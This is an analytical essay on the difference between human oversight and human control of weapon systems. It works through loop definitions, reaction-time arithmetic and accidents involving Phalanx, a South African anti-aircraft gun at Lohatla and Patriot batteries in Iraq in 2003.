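# Human oversight and human control of weapon systems: watching a weapon and being able to stop it

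## What a weapon supervisor can see and what a supervisor can stop

Human oversight of a weapon system means that a person watches it operate. Human control means that a person can change what it does, before or after it fires. The two often occur together, but a person can have one without the other. An operator may watch on a screen as a missile flies to the wrong target and have no way to intervene. If a missile has flown out of sight, its operator may still be able to make it self-destruct but be unable to tell when that is needed.

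The difference matters because weapons have long performed parts of an attack by themselves. The German Zaunkönig ("wren") torpedo of the Second World War ran straight for 400 metres after launch, then switched on two underwater microphones that picked up the noise of a ship's propeller and steered the torpedo toward it. Modern air defences go further, picking out incoming missiles and firing at them while a person watches. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, counted at least 30 countries that had such defences or were developing them. A barrage of missiles or rockets can arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot, so the person at the console supervises instead of firing.

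### The loop labels

Most writers describe the human role in terms of a loop, a machine's cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human *in the loop*, the system does not attack until a person approves or selects the target. With a human *on the loop*, the system attacks by itself unless a person watching it intervenes. With a human *out of the loop*, the system attacks and nobody can intervene. CNAS, the Washington think tank where Scharre and Horowitz worked, gave diplomats at the United Nations much the same definitions (CNAS 2015).

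These labels mostly sort weapons by whether a person must approve an attack, can veto it, or has no say in starting it. They do not specify what anyone can do once a munition is on its way. The definition of "on the loop" includes a power to intervene, but intervening may mean switching off the launcher, which does not stop a missile that has just left it. Scharre and Horowitz acknowledge that an air-defence supervisor may be too late to prevent a wrong engagement but still able to end the system's further operation.

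An essay in the magazine Providence uses the example of a fighter pilot firing an AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991, at an aircraft too far away to see. The pilot finds a track on the radar, establishes that it is hostile and releases the missile. The missile flies to a predetermined volume of space, turns on its own radar, picks up the track and calculates an interception course. There is a human in the loop if the loop includes the pilot's decision to fire, but not if it covers only the missile's choice of course.

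Scharre and Horowitz describe the same kind of shot and add that the pilot cannot recall or control the missile after firing it. Such a missile is a *fire-and-forget munition*, one that guides itself to its target after launch without further input from the operator. The weapon may carry the most reassuring of the three labels because a pilot approves every shot, even though the pilot has no control over the missile once it is fired.

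Several recent writers want to stop using the term "loop" altogether, for different reasons. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer arguing for a different standard, objects that "human in the loop" sets no threshold for how much a person must contribute. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, write mainly about civilian decision software, but they distinguish two meanings of "in the loop" that matter a good deal for weapons. A colleague who keeps someone "in the loop" sends them information and normally expects no action. An engineer's control loop also carries instructions back to the machine. "Human in the loop" can therefore describe a weapon operator who can send the weapon instructions or one who only receives information from it.

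"Oversight" is ambiguous in the same way. Human Rights Watch, quoted by DiNapoli, defines on-the-loop weapons as robots that act under the oversight of an operator who can override them, so "oversight" there includes the power to intervene. Scherer (2016), in *Who's to Blame (Part 2)*, an essay on the law of autonomous weapons, distinguishes monitoring (observing and collecting information on what a weapon does) from control (intervening in real time to change it). Scherer notes that writers often merge the two into "oversight" or "supervision" because in combat neither is an effective check without the other. That is a fair reason to want both, but it doesn't justify using one word for them, which hides the cases where one is missing. Here, oversight means only watching, and a supervisor is whoever has the job of watching, with or without a means of stopping the weapon.

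### One engagement, step by step

An *engagement* is one attack on one target, from the decision to fire to the impact or miss. Military writers treat it as part of a longer sequence that begins when a sensor first detects something. CNAS (2021) gives the two usual names for this sequence, the "detect-to-engage" sequence and the "kill chain". Six steps are enough to show where a supervisor's powers begin and end.

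| Step | What happens | What can stop this attack | What switching the system off does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | A sensor picks up an object | Veto | Prevents the attack |
| Identify | The system or a person classifies the object | Veto | Prevents the attack |
| Select | The system or a person makes it a target | Veto | Prevents the attack |
| Fire | The munition leaves the launcher | The veto expires | Prevents later shots only |
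| Flight | The munition travels to the target | Abort, if the munition accepts one | Prevents later shots; this munition may continue |
| Impact | The munition hits or misses | Nothing | Prevents later shots only |

A *veto* stops an engagement before the weapon fires. An *abort* diverts, disables or destroys a munition after launch. *Deactivation* switches the weapon system off so that it starts no new engagements. Before firing, this works like a veto on every engagement at once, but it may not stop a munition already in flight. This limit matters when interpreting legal texts that address deactivation, such as the United Nations draft on autonomous weapons.

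Whether an operator can abort a strike after launch depends on the munition. Scharre and Horowitz mention the Block IV Tomahawk cruise missile, which operators can retarget in flight through a communications link. A laser-guided bomb flies toward a spot that an aircraft or soldiers on the ground mark with a laser, so whoever controls the laser should be able to move the aim point while the bomb still has room to turn. Other guided munitions cannot receive any input from an operator after launch.

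The *point of no return* is the last moment at which the operator can still change the outcome of an engagement. For a fire-and-forget missile, that moment is the launch. For a missile with a working link, it comes during the flight and always before impact, because the missile needs time to turn away or break up, and its debris will still fall to the ground. A supervisor can therefore watch the last part of an engagement, perhaps in excellent detail, but cannot change its outcome.

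### The time condition

Supervision can change the outcome of an engagement only if the supervisor is quick enough. As arithmetic:

**time to notice + time to decide + time to act + time to transmit < time from the first visible sign of error to the point of no return**

This section introduces the inequality to compare weapons, and it does not come from any of the works cited. The left side already includes transmission time, so the deadline on the right is the last moment at which a command can reach the weapon and still work.

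Suppose, using invented numbers, that a missile flies for 40 seconds and obeys an abort command that reaches it by second 35. Ten seconds after launch, the operator's display shows the missile turning toward the wrong aircraft, which leaves 25 seconds. If the operator needs 6 seconds to notice, 8 to decide and 3 to work the controls, and the signal takes 1 second to travel, the abort takes 18 seconds and succeeds with 7 to spare. If the missile turns at second 20 instead, only 15 seconds remain, and the same operator is 3 seconds late despite making no mistakes. If the missile is fire-and-forget, the point of no return is second 0. Any sign of error that appears after launch then makes the right-hand side negative, and the operator cannot stop the missile, however well trained or alert.

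Scharre (2016) makes a similar argument in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, treating the time between a system's failure and the operator's correction as a key element of risk. Scharre attributes delay to communications and to the time a person needs to understand that something is wrong and work out what to do. Scharre measures from the failure itself, which is earlier than the starting point used above. The weapon can do damage between the failure and its first visible sign, but a supervisor cannot use that time to intervene.

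It is easy to underestimate how long it takes to notice a problem. Scharre gives the example of Air France Flight 447. In 2009 its airspeed sensors froze over the Atlantic and the autopilot disengaged. The trained pilots at the controls took eleven seconds to correctly identify that they had lost their airspeed readings. The aircraft was still flying normally at that point, but they then misread its behaviour until it stalled and crashed, killing all 228 people on board. By comparison, ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an American policy proposal, would set a legal minimum of five seconds for the human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with time-critical defences exempt.

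When a supervisor has far too little time or attention to intervene, a stop button can be worse than having none, because other people will count on it. Scharre gives the example of a driver in a self-driving car moving at highway speed in dense traffic. Giving that driver a steering wheel to grab creates an "illusion of control", particularly if the driver is not paying attention. In a slow car with an attentive driver, the wheel may add real safety.

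A supervisor who fails the condition for one shot may still be able to stop later ones. Suppose an air defence battery malfunctions and fires at a wrong target every 4 seconds, the first launch is the first visible sign, and the supervisor again needs 18 seconds to shut it down. Five missiles leave, at seconds 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16, but the supervisor prevents the sixth launch at second 20. Scharre describes the human in this role as a fail-safe, someone who cannot necessarily prevent a failure but can limit the damage. How much damage the supervisor can prevent depends on the rate of fire and on how much ammunition the weapon carries.

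All this assumes that a sign of error reaches the operator. If a system classifies an airliner as a missile and the display shows only the word "missile", the operator sees the same thing as when the classification is correct, and may see no sign of the error until after impact. The operator therefore needs information that does not depend on the system's own classification, such as data from a second sensor, a flight plan or a radio call. A confidence score from the same software is not enough, because it can be high even when the classification is wrong. Scharre cites an experiment in which image-recognition networks labelled patterns that looked to people like static or wavy lines as animals and other objects, with more than 99.6% confidence.

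A supervisor can have independent information about a target without seeing it directly. The fighter pilot in the earlier example relies on machines for nearly everything, yet can compare the radar track with its altitude, its speed, its response to an electronic friend-or-foe query and the general situation. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, contrast that pilot with a person who sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb goes on. If each press fires a weapon, that person fires every shot and could refuse to fire any of them, but has no basis for deciding when to refuse.

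### Sharkey's five levels

The loop has three positions. Noel Sharkey, who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that wants legal limits on autonomous weapons, prefers a finer scale adapted from research on how people supervise machinery. *Staying in the loop* (2016), a book chapter by Sharkey, presents the scale as a replacement for the talk of autonomy and semi-autonomy, one that would make it easier to see who is responsible for an attack. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, gives the levels in this order:

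1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. A program offers a list of targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. A program selects a target and a person has a restricted time to veto it.
5. A program selects a target and starts the attack without human involvement.

Sharkey regards level 1 as the ideal and would accept the list of targets at level 2 if the operator really deliberates over it. Sharkey rejects the other levels, including approval at level 3, which many people would consider safe. The evidence against level 3 comes from an experiment by the engineer M. L. Cummings with an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. Operators who had to approve the computer's recommendations became significantly less accurate when those recommendations were wrong. Psychologists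 use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it.

The restricted veto at level 4 is the arrangement closest to an automated air defence. Sharkey objects that a short deadline strengthens automation bias and leaves no time for doubt, citing the Patriot batteries that shot down allied aircraft in the Iraq war. Sharkey also argues that letting an attack go ahead unless someone objects undermines presumptions that protect civilians under international humanitarian law, the law of conduct in armed conflict.

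The objection to letting a weapon attack unless its supervisor vetoes the attack applies however long the supervisor has to decide. The objection that the supervisor has too little time is stronger in some cases than in others, but the scale doesn't reflect those differences. A ten-second veto might be useful if a friendly aircraft's identification signal appears on the display in the first second, while a full minute is of little use to a supervisor whose only information is the weapon's own classification of the target.

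Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) adopted the scale with what they called slight modifications, but they changed the supervisor's power at level 4. Sharkey's supervisor has a limited time to use a veto, whereas theirs can override the program's choice of targets and abort an attack as the program selects and engages them, and the definition mentions no time limit. A weapon could satisfy either description and fail the other, so "level 4" is not informative unless it comes with a statement of which power the supervisor has and for how long.

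The one-line definition of level 1 mentions only deliberation before the attack, but in Sharkey's fuller account the operator should know the situation in the target area, be able to perceive and react to changes since the attack was planned, take an active mental part in the attack, have enough time to deliberate, and have a means of rapidly suspending or aborting it. Sharkey then repeats these five requirements as the necessary conditions for meaningful human control. A commander who thinks carefully about a single target before launching a fire-and-forget missile meets the one-line definition but not the full account, because nobody can abort the attack after launch.

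Horowitz and Scharre had already objected to that last condition when Sharkey's committee proposed it in 2014. They argued that projectiles, starting with thrown rocks, could not be called back until some recent munitions gained communications links, so a rule requiring the ability to abort would outlaw weapons as old as the sling. They count fire-and-forget weapons as under effective control because a trained operator understands how the weapon will behave and can choose when to use it.

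This seems right as an argument against requiring an abort for every weapon, but it gets weaker as flight times get longer. A rock lands before much can change. By Scharre and Horowitz's own account, some cruise missiles fly for up to several hours, and in that time civilians can move into a target area that was empty at launch.

Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph from the US Army War College, goes further and argues that people are always in control of autonomous weapons because they design them, give them their missions and decide when and where to use them. Policy, on this view, should not fixate on what an operator can do after activation. Deveraux also observes that the Pentagon's own legal categories translate easily into the loop labels, and thinks those labels draw too much attention to the final moments of a strike. Decisions before launch matter, and for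 many weapons they are the only decisions people make. But an official who defends a weapon by pointing to those decisions should not also offer the person at the screen as a safeguard, because if all the control comes before launch, a supervisor can only watch the munition in flight.

### Three questions for any weapon

Asking whether a weapon has a human supervisor is therefore less useful than asking three narrower questions:

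- What could the supervisor see, and did any of it come from outside the system's own classification?
- Until what moment could the supervisor stop the engagement?
- What kept going after someone switched the system off?

The fighter pilot saw a radar track and whatever else helped establish that it was hostile. The pilot could stop the engagement only before releasing the missile. After that, the missile would keep flying toward its target even if the pilot switched off every weapon on the aircraft.

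## Rapid-fire guns: the Phalanx ship defence and the Lohatla accident

Nobody can steer or recall an unguided shell once it leaves the barrel, but a supervisor may still be able to cut a burst short. How much this helps depends on the rate of fire and how fast people react, both of which are fairly easy to quantify.

### How Phalanx works

Phalanx is a six-barrelled 20 mm gun that defends a warship against missiles that have got past its other defences. Its two radars, computer and gun share a single mount. One radar searches around the ship, and when it picks up an object, the computer calculates the object's speed and course. The computer treats the object as a threat if it is fast enough and heading close enough to the ship. The second radar then tracks it, and the gun turns toward the point where the object will be when the rounds arrive. In automatic mode, the gun opens fire once the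 target is in range. The tracking radar also follows the outgoing rounds, and the computer uses the gap between them and the target to correct the aim.

No step in this sequence identifies the object. Phalanx has no friend-or-foe query of its own, so a friendly aircraft on the wrong course at the wrong speed can meet the same criteria as a missile. The operator sits at a console inside the ship and sees the gun's status and its radar data. Independent information has to come from another source on the ship, such as a larger radar, a radio call or a lookout. Later versions have a thermal camera, but the Navy introduced it after both naval accidents described below.

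The operator's most important decision is which mode to use. In manual mode the system still searches and tracks, but a human in the loop has to fire the gun. In automatic mode the gun fires by itself and the human is on the loop. A "hold fire" command stops the gun from firing without switching off its radars.

Manual mode can also be dangerous. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at the American frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors, and the ship's Phalanx never fired. Its captain, Glenn Brindel, said the gun was in manual and he could not switch it to automatic in time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile*. He had chosen manual to keep the gun from firing on friendly aircraft and ships in crowded waters. Industry sources questioned that reasoning, and other sources told the newspaper that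 even in manual, the radar should have sounded an alarm early enough for the crew to fire.

The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark report* says the gun was in "standby mode" about a minute before the first missile hit, which may or may not be the setting Brindel meant. It also says a lookout reported an incoming missile to the ship's combat information centre, where nobody told the officer in charge of the ship's weapons. In either setting, a person had to bring the gun into action, and the person who could do so didn't get the warning in time.

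### How many rounds are already in the air

When an operator orders Phalanx to hold fire, the gun stops sending out new rounds. The rounds already on their way to the target keep going. If the gun has been firing for at least as long as a round takes to arrive, their number is:

**rounds in the air = rate of fire × time of flight**

The Los Angeles Times' *Shielding U.S. Warships*, a diagram of naval defences from around the time of the 1991 Gulf War, shows Phalanx firing 3,000 rounds a minute, or 50 a second, at missiles one mile (1,609 metres) away. The gun's muzzle velocity is usually given as about 1,100 metres a second, but air slows the rounds. At an assumed average of 1,000 metres a second, each round takes about 1.6 seconds to arrive, so about 80 are in the air when the gun stops.

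A person also needs time to react. An operator who sees the mistake and presses the switch within one second is very fast, but the gun can fire another 50 rounds in that time. In total, 130 rounds would then reach or pass the target after the first sign of error. Later versions of Phalanx fire faster, at a rate usually given as 4,500 rounds a minute, or 75 a second. With the same flight time, about 120 rounds are in the air when fire stops, and a one-second reaction adds 75 more.

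An operator might do better by catching the mistake at the first shot. But if the operator stops the slower gun one second after it opens fire, 50 rounds will already be on their way to the target, and all of them will arrive.

The calculation includes only rounds that have not yet reached the target. Rounds that miss keep flying until they hit something else or fall into the sea, and holding fire cannot stop those either.

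Speed is also why the gun has an automatic mode. One of the Iraqi missiles in the 1991 incident described below flew at 605 knots (about 311 metres a second), fast enough to cover the last mile in 5.2 seconds. The operator in the earlier invented example needed 6 seconds just to notice a problem.

The same shortage of time limits what a supervisor can do when the gun picks the wrong target. Work (2021), a former US deputy defence secretary, writes in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* that two larger American air defences, Patriot and Aegis, can revert quickly to human control. Quickly returning a gun like Phalanx to human control can prevent the next engagement and may shorten the current one, but it is unlikely to save a target the gun has already begun to hit.

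### USS Jarrett and USS Missouri, 1991

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi shore battery fired two Silkworm anti-ship missiles at a group of allied ships that included the battleship USS Missouri and the frigate USS Jarrett. One missile crashed into the sea. The other flew toward Missouri, and both ships launched chaff, radar-reflecting material that draws missiles away. According to Military Wiki's *USS Jarrett (FFG-33)*, a page on a user-edited site, Jarrett's Phalanx, in its automatic target-acquisition mode, locked onto Missouri's chaff and fired a burst. Four rounds hit Missouri, two to three miles away, but injured nobody. The British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down the second missile.

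It is not certain when Jarrett's gun fired. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* describes a second alarm that afternoon, after Gloucester had left. Iraqi troops had blown up an oil well, and another British ship took the smoke for a sign of a missile launch. Missouri fired chaff again, with Jarrett close by. If Jarrett's gun fired during this alarm and not the morning attack, it hit a friendly ship when there was no incoming missile.

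In either case the crew of Jarrett could have prevented the burst by keeping the gun in manual or holding fire when Missouri's chaff went up. The problem was foreseeable. In the newspaper diagram, chaff and electronic jamming come into play at less than two miles and Phalanx at one mile, so a ship's gun is likely to be searching for targets just when its own side is filling the air with false ones. But it would have been strange to ask a crew expecting a missile to turn the gun off at that moment.

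Once the gun fired, Missouri's crew could do nothing about it, and Jarrett's crew could do very little. Even if the rounds had kept up 1,000 metres a second all the way, they would have taken 3.2 seconds to reach the battleship. The gun could have fired 160 rounds in that time. Anyone on Jarrett who waited for a visible hit as a sign of error would have seen it too late to stop any of those rounds.

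### The Yuugiri and the A-6, 1996

On 4 June 1996, during the multinational RIMPAC exercise in the Pacific, the Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer Yuugiri shot down a US Navy A-6 Intruder, a two-seat strike aircraft from the carrier USS Independence (Newdick, 2021, *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*). In the usual account, the aircraft was towing a target for the ship's gunners, and the gun tracked the aircraft instead. Both crew members ejected and survived.

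According to the same account, an officer on the destroyer gave the order to fire before the aircraft was clear of the gun's engagement zone. If so, a person started this engagement, and that person knew independently that a friendly aircraft was towing the target, information the gun lacked. The gun's computer sorts objects by speed and course, which are the same for a towed target and the aircraft pulling it, so it has little to tell them apart.

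It is less clear whether the gun was in automatic mode or an operator fired it by hand after the order. The accident would be classified as a bad approval if an operator fired, and as a bad decision about when to let the gun select targets automatically if it was in automatic mode. In either case, the opportunity to prevent the accident came before the first round. After that, the pilots could only try to get out of the way, and an officer who shouted "hold fire" would have had the same difficulty stopping the gun in time as described earlier.

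### Lohatla, 2007

The worst of these accidents happened on land, at a South African army training centre in the Northern Cape. On 12 October 2007, a twin-barrelled 35 mm Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun turned sideways during a live-fire exercise and shot along a line of other guns, killing nine soldiers.

The defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, described the sequence to Parliament four days later, as recorded in Hansard's *National Assembly* (2007). Eight guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart and facing north, to fire at ground targets 1,500 to 2,000 metres away. It was the unit's first day using live ammunition in the exercise. All the guns were set to manual, which means the crew aims at the target and then clamps the barrel to stop it moving from side to side. In the electric setting, the barrel moves freely within safety boundaries held in a computer.

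The gun at the right-hand end stopped firing, which happens from time to time, and technicians repaired it while the other guns carried on. Then the gun swung completely to the left and one barrel fired a burst of 15 to 20 shots. The burst hit the nearest gun first and killed nine people and injured 15, with casualties at all the guns to the left.

#### How long the gun fired

Whether anyone could have intervened depends on how long the burst lasted, and accounts of this differ widely. Lekota told Parliament that it took an eighth of a second. The written version of the statement, Lekota (2007), in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*, gives "under a second". Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*, a report for the South African technology site ITWeb, quotes the minister's figure as eight shells in two seconds. Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis (2007), in *9 killed in army horror*,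 a newspaper report published the day after the accident, wrote that the gun fired hundreds of shells at 550 a minute, spun through a full circle and emptied two 250-round magazines.

Dividing the rounds by the time, or by the rate of fire, makes it easier to compare these versions.

| Account | Burst as described | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Hansard | 15 to 20 shots from one barrel in an eighth of a second | 7,200 to 9,600 rounds a minute |
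| Lekota, written version | 15 to 20 shots in under a second | More than 900 rounds a minute |
| Engelbrecht | 8 shells in two seconds | 240 rounds a minute |
| Hosken and colleagues | Two 250-round magazines, at 550 rounds a minute | 27 seconds if each barrel fires at that rate, 55 if it is the total for both |

The eighth of a second cannot be right if the gun fires about 550 rounds a minute, which is also the rate usually given for one barrel of this weapon. At that rate, 15 to 20 shots take about 1.6 to 2.2 seconds, which is close to Engelbrecht's two seconds but doesn't fit the eight shells. About two seconds seems the best estimate if the minister had the number of shots right.

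The minister's account of the number of shots is probably more accurate than the newspaper's. Lekota told Parliament that the dead and injured had all been shot from their right, and many lost right hands or right legs. That fits a gun swinging once to the left along the row much better than one spinning in circles. The newspaper also reported five guns in the firing position instead of eight, and gave the magazine capacity as 250 rounds, while Lekota gave it as 137. Hosken and colleagues wrote the newspaper report within a day of the accident, so such errors are unsurprising.

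#### Whether anyone could have stopped it

Hosken and colleagues also reported that a female officer had tried to shut the gun down and failed because "the computer gremlin had taken over". Lekota did not mention such an attempt in his statement. The account is plausible if the gun fired for half a minute, but in two seconds she could hardly have noticed the failure, decided to act and reached the gun. If the account is true, she reached the gun while it was still firing and its controls did not work.

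An experienced captain was the exercise's safety officer, and each gun had a crew of four. Only the faulty gun's own crew were likely to be close enough to reach its controls. The gun would have fired about nine rounds before someone who reacted in one second could stop it, and almost the whole burst if they took two seconds. The seven crews to the left had no control over the faulty gun.

This gun fired nine shots a second, and a shell travelling at 1,000 metres a second would reach the farthest gun in the row, 140 metres away, in about a seventh of a second. Only one or two shells were therefore in flight at any moment, and switching the gun off would have ended the danger almost immediately, if anyone had been able to do it in time. Phalanx has many more rounds in the air, and even an operator who reacts instantly cannot stop them.

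#### Mechanical failure or software

A military board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure. According to the findings the minister announced on 25 January 2008, a connection had broken on gun number 124 between the gearbox that turns the gun and the lever that selects how the crew drives it (Semono, 2008, *Lekota*). A technical committee of independent engineers and scientists learned that a pin had failed on a gun of this kind in another country and that the manufacturer had not told South Africa. Ten of the army's 48 guns had sheared pins. The board recommended redesigning the weapon for safer handling and retesting it before the army accepted it back into service.

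The police reached a similar conclusion. They found no sign of negligence, according to Sowetan's *Doubts over weapons safety* (2007), and the soldiers' union said the police ballistics report pointed to a mechanical malfunction. The union took this as support for its complaints about the age and maintenance of the guns.

The software theory came largely from Richard Young, an engineer who ran a defence electronics company. Just after the accident, Young told ITWeb that he had seen a gun go out of control several times during trials in the 1990s. South Africa was then automating these weapons under an arms embargo, without the manufacturer's help. The testers had put up two steel poles with a rope between them to stop the gun swinging, and it knocked the poles down. Young had also heard that the manufacturer did not design the gun for fully automatic control. Jim O'Halloran, an analyst at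 the defence publisher Jane's, disagreed in Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007). He called the accident tragic, "but it is not a robot gone out of control," and suggested that a jammed shell had set off other ammunition.

The mechanical explanation is better supported. The minister said that the gun was on manual, so it was not relying on the computerised boundaries to hold the barrel still, and a software fault would not explain sheared pins on ten guns. Young's observations are evidence that such guns could go out of control, but they concern different trials a decade earlier. A broken connection to the gearbox explains why the gun turned, but the official account still does not explain why it was firing as it turned. Perhaps the gunner was already shooting when the gun broke loose. The public could not check, because the defence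 force did not release the full report. Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (2008) describes an opposition party demanding its release, and Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT* shows the same party still demanding it under a later minister.

Young had a second objection, which applies even if the board was right about the cause. After the announcement he told Engelbrecht that the gun's end-stops seemed not to have been in place. These are physical barriers that keep a gun from turning outside a chosen arc, and he said they would also have disconnected its electrical and hydraulic systems. The opposition party raised a similar question about fixed safety pins. An end-stop should contain a runaway gun without anyone having to react, whether a pin or a program has failed. If Young was right that the stops were missing, the best chance to prevent the deaths was to fit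 them before the exercise began.

### Does short range make up for the lack of control?

A defender of these guns could accept all this and reply that a supervisor's inability to intervene matters less for a gun than for a missile. Shells do not travel far, some self-destruct in flight, and a burst is over before the situation at the target can change much. The United States directive on autonomous weapons similarly treats supervised local defences as a special case, exempting them from some of its review requirements.

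The point about time is a good one, since the rounds Phalanx fires at a missile a mile away arrive in under two seconds. But rounds keep flying beyond a gun's effective range, which is the distance at which it can reliably hit its intended target. The rounds that struck Missouri had flown two or three times the distance at which the newspaper diagram shows Phalanx engaging missiles. They injured nobody, which may have been partly due to luck and the battleship's thick armour.

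If Jarrett's rounds had destroyed themselves after two kilometres, none would have reached Missouri. The land-based version of Phalanx, which shoots down rockets and mortar bombs over military bases, uses explosive rounds that blow up in the air so that misses do not fall on people below. The naval gun fires solid metal projectiles, which contain no explosive and so cannot self-destruct.

Self-destructing rounds would not have protected the soldiers at Lohatla, who were all within 140 metres of the gun. A round has to reach its target before it destroys itself, and the gun was aiming at targets at least 1,500 metres away. Self-destruction would not have saved the A-6 either, because the aircraft was close enough for the gun to track and hit. Short range and self-destruction protect people far from the gun but do little for those close to it, who in these accidents were all on the gun's own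 side.

Limits set in advance work better at these speeds, because they don't depend on reaction time. At Lohatla an end-stop would not have put any target out of reach, since all the targets lay to the north and the other crews stood to the west. The choice is harder at sea. Jarrett's crew could in principle have kept their Phalanx from firing in Missouri's direction, but then it could not have fired at a missile coming from that direction.

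## Patriot batteries in Iraq in 2003: supervisors who watched and did not stop the shot

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the crew of an American Patriot air defence battery had about a minute to decide what to do about what their display showed as a missile, compared with the second or two a Phalanx operator has to stop a mistake. They fired, and the target was a British jet. Ten days later, Patriot missiles killed a US Navy pilot. Soldiers were watching both engagements and had the means to prevent both launches, so lack of time only partly explains what happened.

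### How Patriot classifies a target and who decides to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, several missile launchers and a truck-mounted control station with two operators. The radar tracks objects in the sky, and a computer classifies each one by how it flies and whether it answers a friend-or-foe query, a radio signal that prompts equipment on friendly aircraft to send back a code. The operators see each object as a symbol on a digital map. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, the display resembles an air-traffic controller's screen, with symbols for friends, foes and unknown objects. Operators must take an extra step to see the measurements behind a symbol, such as the object's speed.

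The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, reported that Patriot's assigned job in Iraq was to stop tactical ballistic missiles, which are short-range rockets that fly in an arc. A battery could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal, but it had no assigned role against aircraft. A friendly aircraft was therefore in danger mainly when the computer classified it as a missile.

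John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, started working on Patriot in the late 1970s. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, the computer helps with the engagement but an operator has to authorise it, so the human is in the loop. In automatic mode, the human is on the loop, and the battery fires unless an operator halts the engagement.

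Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly aircraft fly that high, and in a nuclear war a mistaken shot would have been a minor concern. Patriot works much lower, where its radar picks up aircraft and missiles of every kind. Hawley's early studies supported the view that the automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft, and the Army at first told crews not to use it. But in the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles because a ballistic missile engagement is too fast and complicated for people to work through each step. According to Hawley, this apparent success led the Army to trust the mode far more than it should have.

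Hawley's main complaint about the automatic mode is that operators have few chances to influence how the computer conducts an engagement, short of stopping it. Hawley also mentions batteries in "tactical ballistic missile automatic mode", which suggests that crews could let the system fire by itself at ballistic missiles while still deciding whether to fire at other targets. If so, misclassifying another target as a ballistic missile could let the system fire at it without anyone's approval.

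### The Tornado, 23 March

The first aircraft hit was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, shortly before three in the morning local time. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry, describes what happened. As the Tornado began to descend toward its base, its flight profile met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The battery crew's display showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent a friend-or-foe query and got no answer. The crew fired in self-defence, and their missile killed the pilot and the navigator instantly.

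It isn't clear which mode the battery was in. The British summary says the crew launched the missile, which suggests that somebody authorised it, but the Defense Science Board called Patriot's operating protocol during the war "largely automatic". The British inquiry also lists "autonomous" operation among the causes, but this means the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that it fired by itself. The crew either approved the engagement or let it go ahead, and either way they had about a minute.

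A minute is a long time in air defence, but it helps only a crew that sees a sign of error, and this crew did not recognise one. The symbol marked the track as a missile, the track was heading toward them, and the query had gone unanswered, so everything on the display was consistent.

Several things could have raised a doubt, and the crew had none of them:

- The Tornado's friend-or-foe equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that produced no warning in the cockpit. The airmen thought it was working.
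- The battery could send the encrypted query (Mode 4) but did not have the codes for a simpler one (Mode 1) that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, so they did not have the wider picture of who was flying where.

The inquiry thought a better picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft with broken equipment. It also found that the computer's criteria were much too broad, because programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of those Iraq was known to have.

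Another reason to doubt the alarm was that anti-radiation missiles are usually carried by aircraft, and no Iraqi aircraft flew during the war. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, told the Los Angeles Times that almost by definition any aircraft in the sky was American or British. A crew that kept this in mind might have asked what could have launched the missile on their screen. But the inquiry found that the crew's training had focused on generic threats rather than on those specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms.

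US Central Command, the American headquarters for the region, put more weight on the aircraft's broken equipment. Its investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules but listed those rules among the causes. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

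That is easier to say afterwards. If the symbol had been correct, waiting could have cost the crew their radar and possibly their lives.

### The F-16, 24 March

The next day a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. Fox News reported from a Central Command briefing that the pilot fired an anti-radiation missile at the source of the signal, damaging the radar but hurting nobody. The Los Angeles Times described the lock as preparation for firing a Patriot missile. Coyle suggested the pilot may have thought the radar belonged to an Iraqi battery.

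It is not publicly known what the Patriot operators saw, how long they had, or whether they had received any order to fire. The only account of the mode the battery was in comes from StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003), which claims, without naming a source, that the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic. The mortars may have entered the story by mistake. Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter who was with the battery, told CBS News (*The Patriot Flawed?*) that when the F-16's missile hit, everyone thought they were under Iraqi mortar attack.

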